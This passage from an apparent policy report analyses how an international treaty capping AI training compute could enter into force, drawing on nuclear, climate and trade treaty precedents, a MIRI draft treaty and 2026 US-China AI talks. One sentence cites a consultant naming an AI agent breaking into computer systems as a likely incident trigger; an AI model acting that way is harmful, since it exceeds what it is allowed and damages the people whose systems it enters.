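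The negotiators of the test ban chose a much longer list of states whose consent was required: the 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament, where the treaty was negotiated, that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a condition that included India, Israel and Pakistan. India objected to its consent being required and blocked the text in the Conference, which works by consensus. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

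By September 2025, 187 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 178 had ratified it, according to *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025) by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the ban. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specified states ratify it, and ratifications were still missing from nine of them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) describes the same requirement still preventing entry into force a year later.

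Any state whose required ratification is missing can block entry into force, however little it contributes to the problem. Egypt has no nuclear weapons, but its refusal to ratify blocks the test ban just as an American refusal does. Egypt has used this position to press other demands. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports Egypt's argument that the test ban cannot enter into force unless every state joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear powers disarm as that treaty requires.

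A long list of required ratifications also weakens the pressure on each state that has not ratified. A single holdout would take all the blame for the delay, but with nine ratifications missing, each government can point out that its own would change nothing by itself. The states that have ratified hold conferences every two years to encourage the rest, but they cannot remove a state from the list. A draft declaration for the CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025) acknowledged "no tangible progress" since 2023 among the nuclear-weapon states that had yet to ratify.

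### A share of the activity

Under a share condition, a treaty enters into force only when the states that have ratified it account for a set share of some activity, so states with larger shares have more influence over whether it does. If the threshold is 55 percent, a state with more than 45 percent can block the treaty alone, while smaller states can block it only by withholding ratification together. The state whose ratification is decisive can change as others decline to ratify.

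The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 16*, on the UN Environment Programme's website, sets 1 January 1989 as the starting date, provided that at least eleven parties representing two-thirds of estimated 1986 global consumption of the chemicals had ratified by then. Otherwise the protocol would start ninety days after both conditions were met. The target date let producers plan for the restrictions. Governments met both conditions in time. The protocol also restricted trade with non-parties, which gave the remaining states a reason to join.

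Kyoto's 55 percent threshold initially gave no single state a veto. The United States had the largest share of the group's 1990 emissions, at 36 percent, but the other states' 64 percent was still nine points more than the protocol needed. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, Russia, with 17 percent, could block the protocol alone, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. Japan, with 8.5 percent, could block it with the help of one medium-sized emitter, such as Australia. Australia, which accounted for 2.1 percent, stayed out until December 2007, according to MCTIC's *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2010), a table from Brazil's science ministry.

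Russia and Japan won larger allowances for carbon absorbed by their forests in the 2001 talks on the Kyoto Protocol. In May 2004, the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help the protocol's chances of ratification in Russia. Russia ratified it that November. The protocol had met its 55-country requirement in 2002, according to Greenpeace, so the missing share of emissions alone delayed its entry into force by more than two years.

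The Paris negotiators kept both numbers but counted every country's emissions. On the UN's figures, China had about 20 percent and the United States about 18. The other countries had 62 percent between them, so they could have brought the agreement into force even if both had refused. The two governments ratified together in September 2016, and the EU's instrument met the final threshold on 5 October, according to WRI's *Paris Agreement Crosses Final Threshold to Enter into Force* (2016). The United Nations' *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016* (2016) reported that 73 countries and the EU had joined by then.

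### Why states agree to a minimum

A minimum participation requirement lets a state promise to act only if enough others do. Suppose ten identical states are considering a restriction. Each participant loses 4 units of benefit, and every state, whether or not it takes part, gains 1 unit for each participant. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 3. If the other nine take part, a state gains 6 by joining them and 9 by staying out. Without an entry-into-force condition, none would join.

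Suppose the treaty binds nobody until five states ratify. If four have done so, the fifth gets 1 unit by ratifying and nothing by refusing, so it ratifies. A sixth would get 2 units by joining and 5 by staying out, so membership stops at five. If the treaty instead requires all ten states to ratify, each gets 6 units and none can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. But any one state can then leave everyone with nothing by refusing to ratify.

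Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why states that want to avoid the costs of a treaty would accept a minimum number of participants. In their model, the states decide both the minimum and whether to sign. The resulting coalition includes only some of the states and depends on the minimum to hold together. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, showed in a related model that players who vote on the minimum can form a coalition of efficient size. Real negotiators know less about one another's costs than the players in such models do, and may set the minimum too high.

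A minimum-participation requirement does not bring in states beyond the minimum or make members comply. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. It considers trade restrictions powerful but doubts that governments would always carry out the threat, or that others would accept it as legitimate. It therefore recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. The equivalent for AI would be linked agreements on reporting and on a training cap, each with its own entry-into-force condition.

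Climate treaties are an imperfect model for AI agreements. A country that keeps burning coal after others stop saves money but does not usually become a greater military threat to them, while one that keeps training larger AI models might. The value of an AI cap therefore depends on which states have joined as well as how many. If five small states and the United States accepted a cap while China did not, American legislators might consider their country worse off than with no treaty. Only an entry-into-force condition based on a named list of states or a carefully chosen share can rule out that result.

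### A hypothetical waiting time

Suppose that states decide independently, that each takes 18 months on average to ratify, and that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that a state that has waited a year is no closer to ratifying than it was at the start. Two states would then both ratify within two years about 54 percent of the time. The 18-month average is invented, but it is not far from the record of investment treaties, in which about half of the pairs of states both ratified within two years.

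If ratification by any five of twenty states brings the treaty into force, the first ratification arrives after 18/20 months on average, the second 18/19 months later, and so on. All five take an average of 18 × (1/20 + 1/19 + 1/18 + 1/17 + 1/16), or about 5 months. If the treaty requires ratification by five named states, the average is 18 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 41 months, including 18 months between the fourth ratification and the fifth.

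| Condition (hypothetical) | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Any 5 of 20 states | 5 months |
| Any 10 of 20 states | 12 months |
| 2 named states | 27 months |
| 2 named states and any 3 of the other 18 | 27 months |
| 5 named states | 41 months |
| All 20 states | 65 months |

Requiring three unnamed states to ratify, in addition to two named ones, delays entry into force by only a few days, because three of the eighteen have almost always ratified by the time both named states have. A treaty can therefore require wider support with almost no delay, as long as it does not name the additional states.

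At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, developers would need about 37 percent less computation to reach the same capability after 5 months, and about one forty-third of the original amount after 41 months.

The calculation also leaves out permanent refusals. If each state had an independent 10 percent chance of never ratifying, a treaty that required five named states would have a 41 percent chance of never entering into force, while one that required any five of twenty would almost certainly enter into force. In practice, states watch each other. Treaties that require named states would take even longer if governments waited to see what a rival did, but a joint ceremony could bring them into force much sooner.

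### What share of AI compute would make each power indispensable?

Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75 percent of the performance in their dataset was in the United States and about 15 percent in China. On these figures, the United States could by itself block any treaty that must be ratified by states holding more than 25 percent of world AI compute before it enters into force, while China could do so only if the threshold were above 85 percent.

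| Share of AI compute required | Could it start without the United States? | Could it start without China? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Yes, with China and some others | Yes |
| 55 percent, as in Kyoto and Paris | No | Yes, and the United States alone would be enough |
| 80 percent | No | Yes, with some others |
| 88 percent | No | No, and the two together would be enough |
| 95 percent | No | No, and it would also need half of what the rest of the world has |

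The 55 percent rule from the climate treaties would work badly for AI because the United States could meet it alone. The agreement could then enter into force while China stayed out and kept training models. To require both countries to join without giving any other country a veto, negotiators would have to set the threshold between about 85 and 90 percent.

That range is narrower than the likely error in the data. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, and the distribution has probably changed since. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. If China's true share were 10 percent and the American share 80 percent, the other countries, including the United States, could meet an 88 percent threshold without China.

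The Montreal and Kyoto protocols avoided disputes over changing figures by using a past year's data, and AI negotiators could similarly put a fixed table of shares in an annex. They would have to agree on the table before inspectors had counted any chips, because inspections would begin only under the treaty. They would also have to decide whether a data centre that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts towards China's share or Malaysia's.

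A condition based on share of chip production would create a different problem. If a treaty required ratification by states with 55 percent of advanced chip production, it might never enter into force without Taiwan, which cannot ratify most treaties. These problems make a share condition hard to recommend for AI. If the purpose is to ensure that the United States and China are both bound, the treaty can name them instead.

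### A trigger that names the United States and China

Making a treaty's entry into force depend on a particular state's ratification does little harm if the treaty would be pointless without that state. China could demand easier access to American chips in exchange for ratifying a cap whether or not the treaty named China, because the United States would not accept a cap alone. The mistake in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was to give vetoes over entry into force to states whose absence the others could have tolerated, at least for a time.

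By that standard, a treaty capping AI training should require ratification by the United States and China, and perhaps no one else, before it enters into force. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next competitor might reach the same level in a couple of years. The two countries could therefore start by themselves, but they would have to recruit or restrain other states quickly.

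The main danger is that the United States and China each wait for the other to ratify, as both seem to have done with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They could reduce this risk by completing domestic approval separately and then depositing their ratifications at the same ceremony. The Soviet Union and the United States did this for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, as did the United States and China for the Paris Agreement. This would not help if the US Senate rejected the agreement or never voted on it.

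### A coalition that starts without them

Governments could require only a small number of ratifications, so that an AI agreement can enter into force without the leading AI states. The clearest precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which needed fifty ratifications. Negotiators adopted it in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty has not required any state to dismantle them.

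A training cap among middle powers would have a similar weakness. Together they had only about 10 percent of the compute in the 2025 estimate, and a company could move a large training run to a country outside the agreement. An evaluation agreement would be more useful because its members could bar any model from sale in their markets until their own institutes had tested it. American and Chinese companies would then have to give the institutes access or lose customers, even though neither government had ratified.

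The coalition could gain more influence by including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because of their role in the chip supply chain. Requiring all three to ratify would give each a veto over entry into force and, on the hypothetical figures above, raise the average wait to 33 months. Requiring any two of them would take about 15 months. The agreement would also have to specify whose ratification counts for the Netherlands if the EU has exclusive power over the subject.

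One treaty could serve both purposes if its parts took effect under different conditions. Reporting and evaluation could begin after any eight ratifications, while the cap would begin only when the United States and China had both joined. The early members would gain experience with inspections, and neither large power would have to stop training before the other. The eight states might hesitate to pay for an inspectorate whose main task might never begin, so the early stage would have to be worthwhile by itself.

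### Waiver clauses

A waiver clause lets states that have ratified a treaty bring it into force for themselves before the full condition is met. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, opened for signature in February 1967. Its full condition was even harder to meet than the test ban's because it required every state in the region to ratify, outside powers to accept two protocols, and the members to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA.

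But each state could waive these requirements for itself. The treaty then applied among the states that had done so, and once there were eleven, they could set up its organisation. They reached that number in 1969. Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive the requirements, so the treaty did not bind it until 1994. In 2002 Cuba became the last state in the region to ratify, so without the waiver the treaty would have taken at least thirty-five years to enter into force.

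The Latin American waiver accommodated cautious states like Brazil, since no state had to accept the ban while a neighbour remained free of it. A waiver by majority vote would be faster but riskier. If a government had persuaded its legislature to accept an AI cap because China would also be bound, the vote could leave it bound without China. Individual waivers avoid this risk. They seem best suited to duties that are useful even among a few states, such as reporting and evaluation, but few governments would waive the condition for a cap.

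A waiver also reduces what a reluctant state can gain by withholding ratification. Egypt would have less leverage for its demands if other states could begin the test ban's inspections among themselves.

### The clause missing from the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, ranging from purpose and definitions to revision and withdrawal, but none covers signature, ratification or entry into force. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also omits them. The omission is understandable in a text presented as an illustration, but several provisions depend on the date of entry into force. In the web version, states have 120 days from that date to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities. Both versions provide for a review conference three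 years after entry into force.

If governments signed the draft as it stands, without agreeing a condition elsewhere, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and the treaty could not enter into force until every negotiating state had consented to be bound. With forty states at the conference, the average wait would be almost six and a half years on the hypothetical figures above. Each state would also have a veto, although the draft is meant to let the United States and China lead.

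The treaty's other provisions limit which conditions for entry into force could work. In the version by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval, on site, for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. If the treaty entered into force without China, nobody could lawfully approve such a run. The web version instead creates a council that two states could not fill. It has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten must be present for it to make any decision.

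For the version led by the United States and China, a workable set of additions might be:

- The agreement enters into force fourteen days after the United States, China and any eight other states have ratified.
- Later members are bound thirty days after they deposit their ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- If the full condition is not met within two years, any state that has ratified may apply the reporting and evaluation rules with others that choose to do so.
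- Existing models are exempt only if developers finished them before a calendar date written in the text.
- A named depositary receives the ratifications, and separate provisions explain how to count the EU and how Taiwan can take part.

A fixed calendar date would remove an ambiguity in the present draft, which treats models differently if they existed before the agreement "entered into force". A state that joined two years after the agreement took effect could argue that, for that state, it entered into force on the day it joined. Its companies could then keep any model they had trained during those two years.

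The wait after the last ratification also needs more care than in earlier treaties, because AI developers could keep running large computations before the limits apply. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed 180 days, which chemical plants could use to prepare for inspectors, and the Paris Agreement allowed thirty. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, running at half its maximum speed, could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in thirty days, more than a hundred times the draft's cap, and six times as much in 180 days. Scher and colleagues want inspectors at every cluster of more than 10,000 such chips on the first day, so governments would have to find the sites and train the staff before the last ratification.

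## Acting before ratification is complete

A government that signs an AI treaty may wait years for its own legislature to approve it, and then for other countries' legislatures to do the same. In the meantime, the signatories can apply part of the treaty provisionally, set up its organisation, or exercise restraint as long as the others do. Governments can also begin with a non-binding instrument and leave the treaty for later. Only provisional application makes any of the treaty's own duties legally binding before it enters into force.

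### Provisional application

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states apply a treaty provisionally, in whole or in part, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. They can choose when provisional application starts, for example on the day of signature. The duties are binding while it lasts.

The main weakness is that a state can leave easily. Unless the states agree otherwise, it only has to notify the others that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 25 sets no notice period. A state could therefore read six months of reports on its rivals' training runs, then stop reporting its own as soon as it notifies them. Drafters can make this harder by requiring advance notice.

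The EU and Canada have provisionally applied most of their trade agreement, CETA, since September 2017. Either side can end provisional application with one to two months' notice. The Council of the European Union also declared in 2016 that it would end if a member state formally notified the Council that ratification had permanently failed. Cyprus's parliament voted against CETA in 2020, but Cyprus sent no such notice, possibly because doing so could have ended provisional application for the whole EU.

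The Energy Charter Treaty shows how much provisional application can cost a government. Russia signed this treaty on energy trade and investment in 1994 but never ratified it. Article 45 required each signatory to apply the treaty provisionally to the extent consistent with its constitution and laws. States could opt out by declaration, but Russia did not.

After the Russian government broke up the oil company Yukos over tax claims, the company's majority shareholders began arbitration in 2005. Russia argued that its law did not allow foreign arbitrators to decide such a dispute under an unratified treaty. In 2009 the arbitrators ruled that Russian law permitted provisional application in general, so the whole treaty applied, including its arbitration clause. In 2014 they awarded the shareholders about $50 billion.

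A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016, ruling that the arbitration clause itself conflicted with Russian law. An appeal court reinstated them in 2020, and Russia lost its last appeal in the Netherlands in October 2025. Russia had stopped applying the treaty in 2009, but for another twenty years the treaty protects investments made during provisional application.

The parties therefore spent more than a decade litigating the words "to the extent". An AI treaty could avoid the problem by listing the articles that apply early. The protocol to New START listed the provisions that the United States and Russia would apply from signature. An AI treaty's list might include reports of training runs but leave out inspections, which need more domestic law.

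Some constitutions restrict provisional application or rule it out. Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica made reservations to Article 25. Colombia's 1991 constitution now allows provisional application for some economic agreements if the government sends the text to Congress as soon as it begins. In 2016, Germany's constitutional court allowed CETA's provisional application only for subjects within the EU's powers, and only if Germany could end it unilaterally.

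The rules on provisional application are looser in the jurisdictions that matter most for AI evaluations and compute. The EU's Council can authorise it when it authorises signature, without Parliament's consent, although it waited for Parliament's vote on CETA. Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 restricts only ratification, so ministers can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before the 21 sitting days have passed. An American president needs the same authority to apply a treaty provisionally as to make an executive agreement. Each government would still need domestic law to make companies report.

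Provisional application has also worked for disarmament. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, it agreed to apply the Convention during the thirty days before it was legally bound. International inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the Convention entered into force for Syria. They could go quickly because their organisation had already existed for sixteen years. The first AI treaty would have no inspectors to send unless governments had set up an organisation in advance.

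### A preparatory commission for compute

The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, to have its monitoring system ready when it entered into force. The treaty is still not in force, but the commission has built more than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. This network monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and tests the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

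Membership of the commission depends on signature, so the United States and China both take part without having ratified. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but said it would keep operating its stations. The commission cannot inspect the site of a suspected test, because the power to do so begins only when the treaty enters into force. Since the early 2000s, the United States has refused to pay for preparing such inspections.

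On the day they sign, governments could pass a resolution creating a similar commission for compute reporting. An early task would be to agree on a common way to count FLOP, since developers can split a training run across several data centres or build one model from another. The commission could also set up a secure database, train inspectors and rehearse inspections with data centres that volunteered. This preparation would matter for the MIRI draft, which requires inspectors at the largest clusters on its first day. The Chemical Weapons Convention also had a preparatory commission, and its inspectors started work in June 1997, just over a month after the Convention entered into force.

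The comparison with the test ban is weaker for detecting violations. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that other countries can record from their own territory, but a training run sends no signal abroad. Scher and colleagues suggest pilot projects that use satellite data and public sources, and they list power consumption and whistleblowers as ways to find chips. These methods might reveal an undeclared data centre, but they would be much less useful for telling whether a known one was training a new model or running an old one.

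An interim commission would depend on what governments and companies chose to report. It could still compare those reports with chip sales and electricity use, and find out which definitions caused confusion before anyone had to defend them in a dispute.

### Restraint without a treaty in force

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without negotiating a treaty or asking a legislature to approve one.

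Acting this quickly left neither side with a right to inspect the other. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its promises, and outsiders could not determine whether this was true. Both leaders also had a special reason to hurry, because a coup had nearly removed Gorbachev that August and both governments worried about who would control Soviet warheads.

SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, shows that states can observe a treaty that never enters into force. President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The United States stayed within the main limits until November 1986, when it deliberately exceeded one of them.

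The Soviet Union never made the cuts the treaty would have required, from about 2,500 covered missile launchers and bombers to 2,250. Informal observance seems better at holding weapons near existing levels than at reducing them. Similarly, a government might refrain from training runs for military AI larger than any it had already done, but it would be less likely to hand over chips it already owned.

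Both examples involved weapons that governments controlled, and satellites could count many of the launchers covered by SALT II. A president could order similar restraint in the government's own training runs, but not in private developers' runs.

### What makes a non-binding instrument hold

Governments choose non-binding instruments largely because they can conclude them quickly and change them easily. In a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States praised their flexibility and "minimal procedural or other requirements". Non-binding instruments can also be demanding. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised to give 42 days' notice of military exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Each state also agreed to accept up to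 three inspections a year on its territory and could not refuse them. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in 1987.

Nobody could have sued a government for breaking these promises. Governments kept them because the promises were specific enough to check, and because a state that refused an inspection could expect others to refuse in return. A promise to notify other governments of training runs above a compute threshold could work in much the same way.

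The political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 is much vaguer. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsers' promises include reviewing new systems for compliance with international law, training the people who use them and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. No outsider has a right to check, so an endorser could neglect most of these promises unnoticed. The declaration may still help officials who want better testing inside their own defence ministries.

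Even a precise promise between governments does not oblige a company to admit evaluators, because the company is not a party to it and no domestic law requires the company to comply. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies instead on promises by the companies themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

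The signatories promised controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu's summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) included the instruction to "police yourselves".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and the text sets no common testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, or give a strict one too little access, and still claim to have kept its promise. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law, but until then the United States could not use it to guarantee another country's evaluators access to an American model.

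The same difficulty affects the voluntary pre-release reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he had postponed an earlier signing because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the president to release the confidential framework behind the reviews. Secrecy may persuade developers to take part, but Congress and other governments cannot judge a testing system whose rules they have not seen.

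### The US-China talks of 2026

The September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The United States and China did agree to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official accounts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

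China's foreign ministry later said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt that wording. The difference hardly matters in talks that impose no duties, but it would matter in a treaty. The White House ordered officials in September to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", and China might not agree that the definition covers the same systems.

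As of September, the US and China had not announced when the incident channel would start, which incidents would trigger it or what information they would share through it, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He expects both governments to need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. The channel would therefore need much of the same domestic law as a reporting treaty.

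In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. There seems to be no public record of a separate formal round that month.

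The best-known result from Shenzhen was the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. It is broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of it from the talks, so its scope depends on each side's account. Bessent said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the Chinese version quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

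In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In Shenzhen, President Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, had suggested after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

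Military contacts have developed further. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Yet a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in early December, partly because American officials disagreed about it. The two presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

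### MIRI's staged path

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes how talks like these could lead to its proposed treaty. Scher and colleagues call this path a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In the first stage, the leaders of the United States and China issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Governments start tracking chips, publish limited information and pay for research on verification.

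The second stage adds secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, the two countries confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems can do, which hardware they run on, and where the data centres are. They do not share weights or algorithms. They also give advance notice of training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Other countries make joint declarations on safe development, and commitments then build towards the formal agreement.

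| Step in the MIRI path | Known position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration by the two leaders | Oral understanding on military AI, with no published text |
| No first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | No commitment announced |
| Secure channel between officials | Agreed in principle, with no starting date announced in September |
| Annual confidential disclosures | None announced |
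| Advance notice of large training runs | None announced |

The United States and China have therefore started on part of the second stage without finishing the first. That order could work, since an emergency channel requires less trust than a promise about cyberattacks. Advance notice of training runs is the difficult step, because it would be the first to reveal what private developers plan to do. Governments could start by giving notice of their own military runs, but they would most want to hide those. They could instead start with commercial runs and rely on companies to volunteer, but then a missing notice might only mean that a company had declined to take part.

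### Do interim measures delay ratification?

The main objection to interim measures is that they give governments most of what they want without a ratification vote, leaving them little reason to push for one. For example, countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally in January 1948, expecting a new International Trade Organization to take over. The US Congress never approved the organisation's charter, and President Truman gave up on it in 1950. The provisional arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

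Still, governments cut tariffs greatly during those 47 years. If reporting of training runs worked as well under a provisional arrangement, the missing ratifications might matter little. The test ban is a more worrying precedent. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and the monitoring network has resolved many of the doubts that senators raised in 1999 about detecting tests. Yet the Senate has not voted on the treaty again, and the informal halt to testing probably made a vote seem less urgent.

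Interim measures can also bypass legislatures and then end when legislators object. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran applied its Additional Protocol provisionally from January 2016 and was supposed to seek its parliament's approval later. The United States left the deal in 2018. In December 2020 the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the protocol unless other countries lifted sanctions, and the extra inspections ended the following February. The parliament might have done the same if it had already approved the protocol, but it would have had to reverse its own decision. The democratic objection is stronger in the case of Russia's liability to the Yukos shareholders, which arose from a treaty that the Russian parliament had never approved.

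Supporters reply that interim measures build the evidence and trust that ratification needs. The Stockholm Document, in which Moscow accepted foreign inspectors at its military exercises, supports this view. Fifteen months later, Moscow signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let American inspectors visit Soviet missile sites. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988. Gorbachev's wider change of policy may explain both agreements, but the earlier inspections at least gave each side practical experience before it accepted more intrusive ones.

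For reporting on AI, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Governments have little experience of exchanging information about training runs, and a year of reports would show legislators what a treaty would reveal and cost. A voluntary cap is riskier because governments could claim to have dealt with the problem while a developer that refused to comply kept training larger models.

Legislatures can limit the danger by making interim measures expire. In Switzerland, provisional application ends if the government does not send the treaty to parliament within six months. An AI treaty could copy this rule for its reporting provisions, perhaps with a one-year deadline. The American government took almost four years to send the Additional Protocol to the Senate, and under such a rule it would have lost access to other countries' reports after one year. A deadline for submitting the treaty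 seems fairer than one for approving it, because a government can control when it submits a treaty but not how legislators vote.

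## Changing an agreement's rules without a new ratification

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a treaty that took three years to enter into force would need a cap of about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to restrict capability as much as a cap of 10^24 did at signature. At a sixfold rate, it would need a cap of about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring training runs. Sixteen H100 chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that much computation in about a week.

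If every cut needed a new round of ratifications, the cap would never catch up. Negotiators in other fields have found faster ways to change a treaty's rules, but most of these methods take some control away from legislatures.

### How uncertain the rate is

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability score and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given score was falling. Its central estimate was sixfold a year, but results for the three model families behind it ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

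Some more recent estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how fast the compute that later developers needed to match an existing capability fell. It found a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, though its author expects about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Catch-up progress is arguably the right measure for a cap, which has to stop latecomers as well as leaders.

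| Assumed yearly gain | What 10^24 FLOP could match after three years | Cap that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Sixfold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI) | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| Twentyfold (MIRI) | 8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The top and bottom values in the last column differ by a factor of a thousand. The estimates are poor partly because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and partly because models soon reach the top score on most tests. Progress may also not follow a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a cap that fell at the rate measured for the largest models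 would be stricter than necessary for small ones. However, the paper's result is extrapolated from small experiments by a factor of about 100,000.

A threshold can also become too low for its purpose. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a reporting rule aimed at a handful of developers could soon cover dozens. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which brings any fixed threshold within reach of more companies. The parties therefore need a way to raise or lower the threshold by amounts they cannot know in advance.

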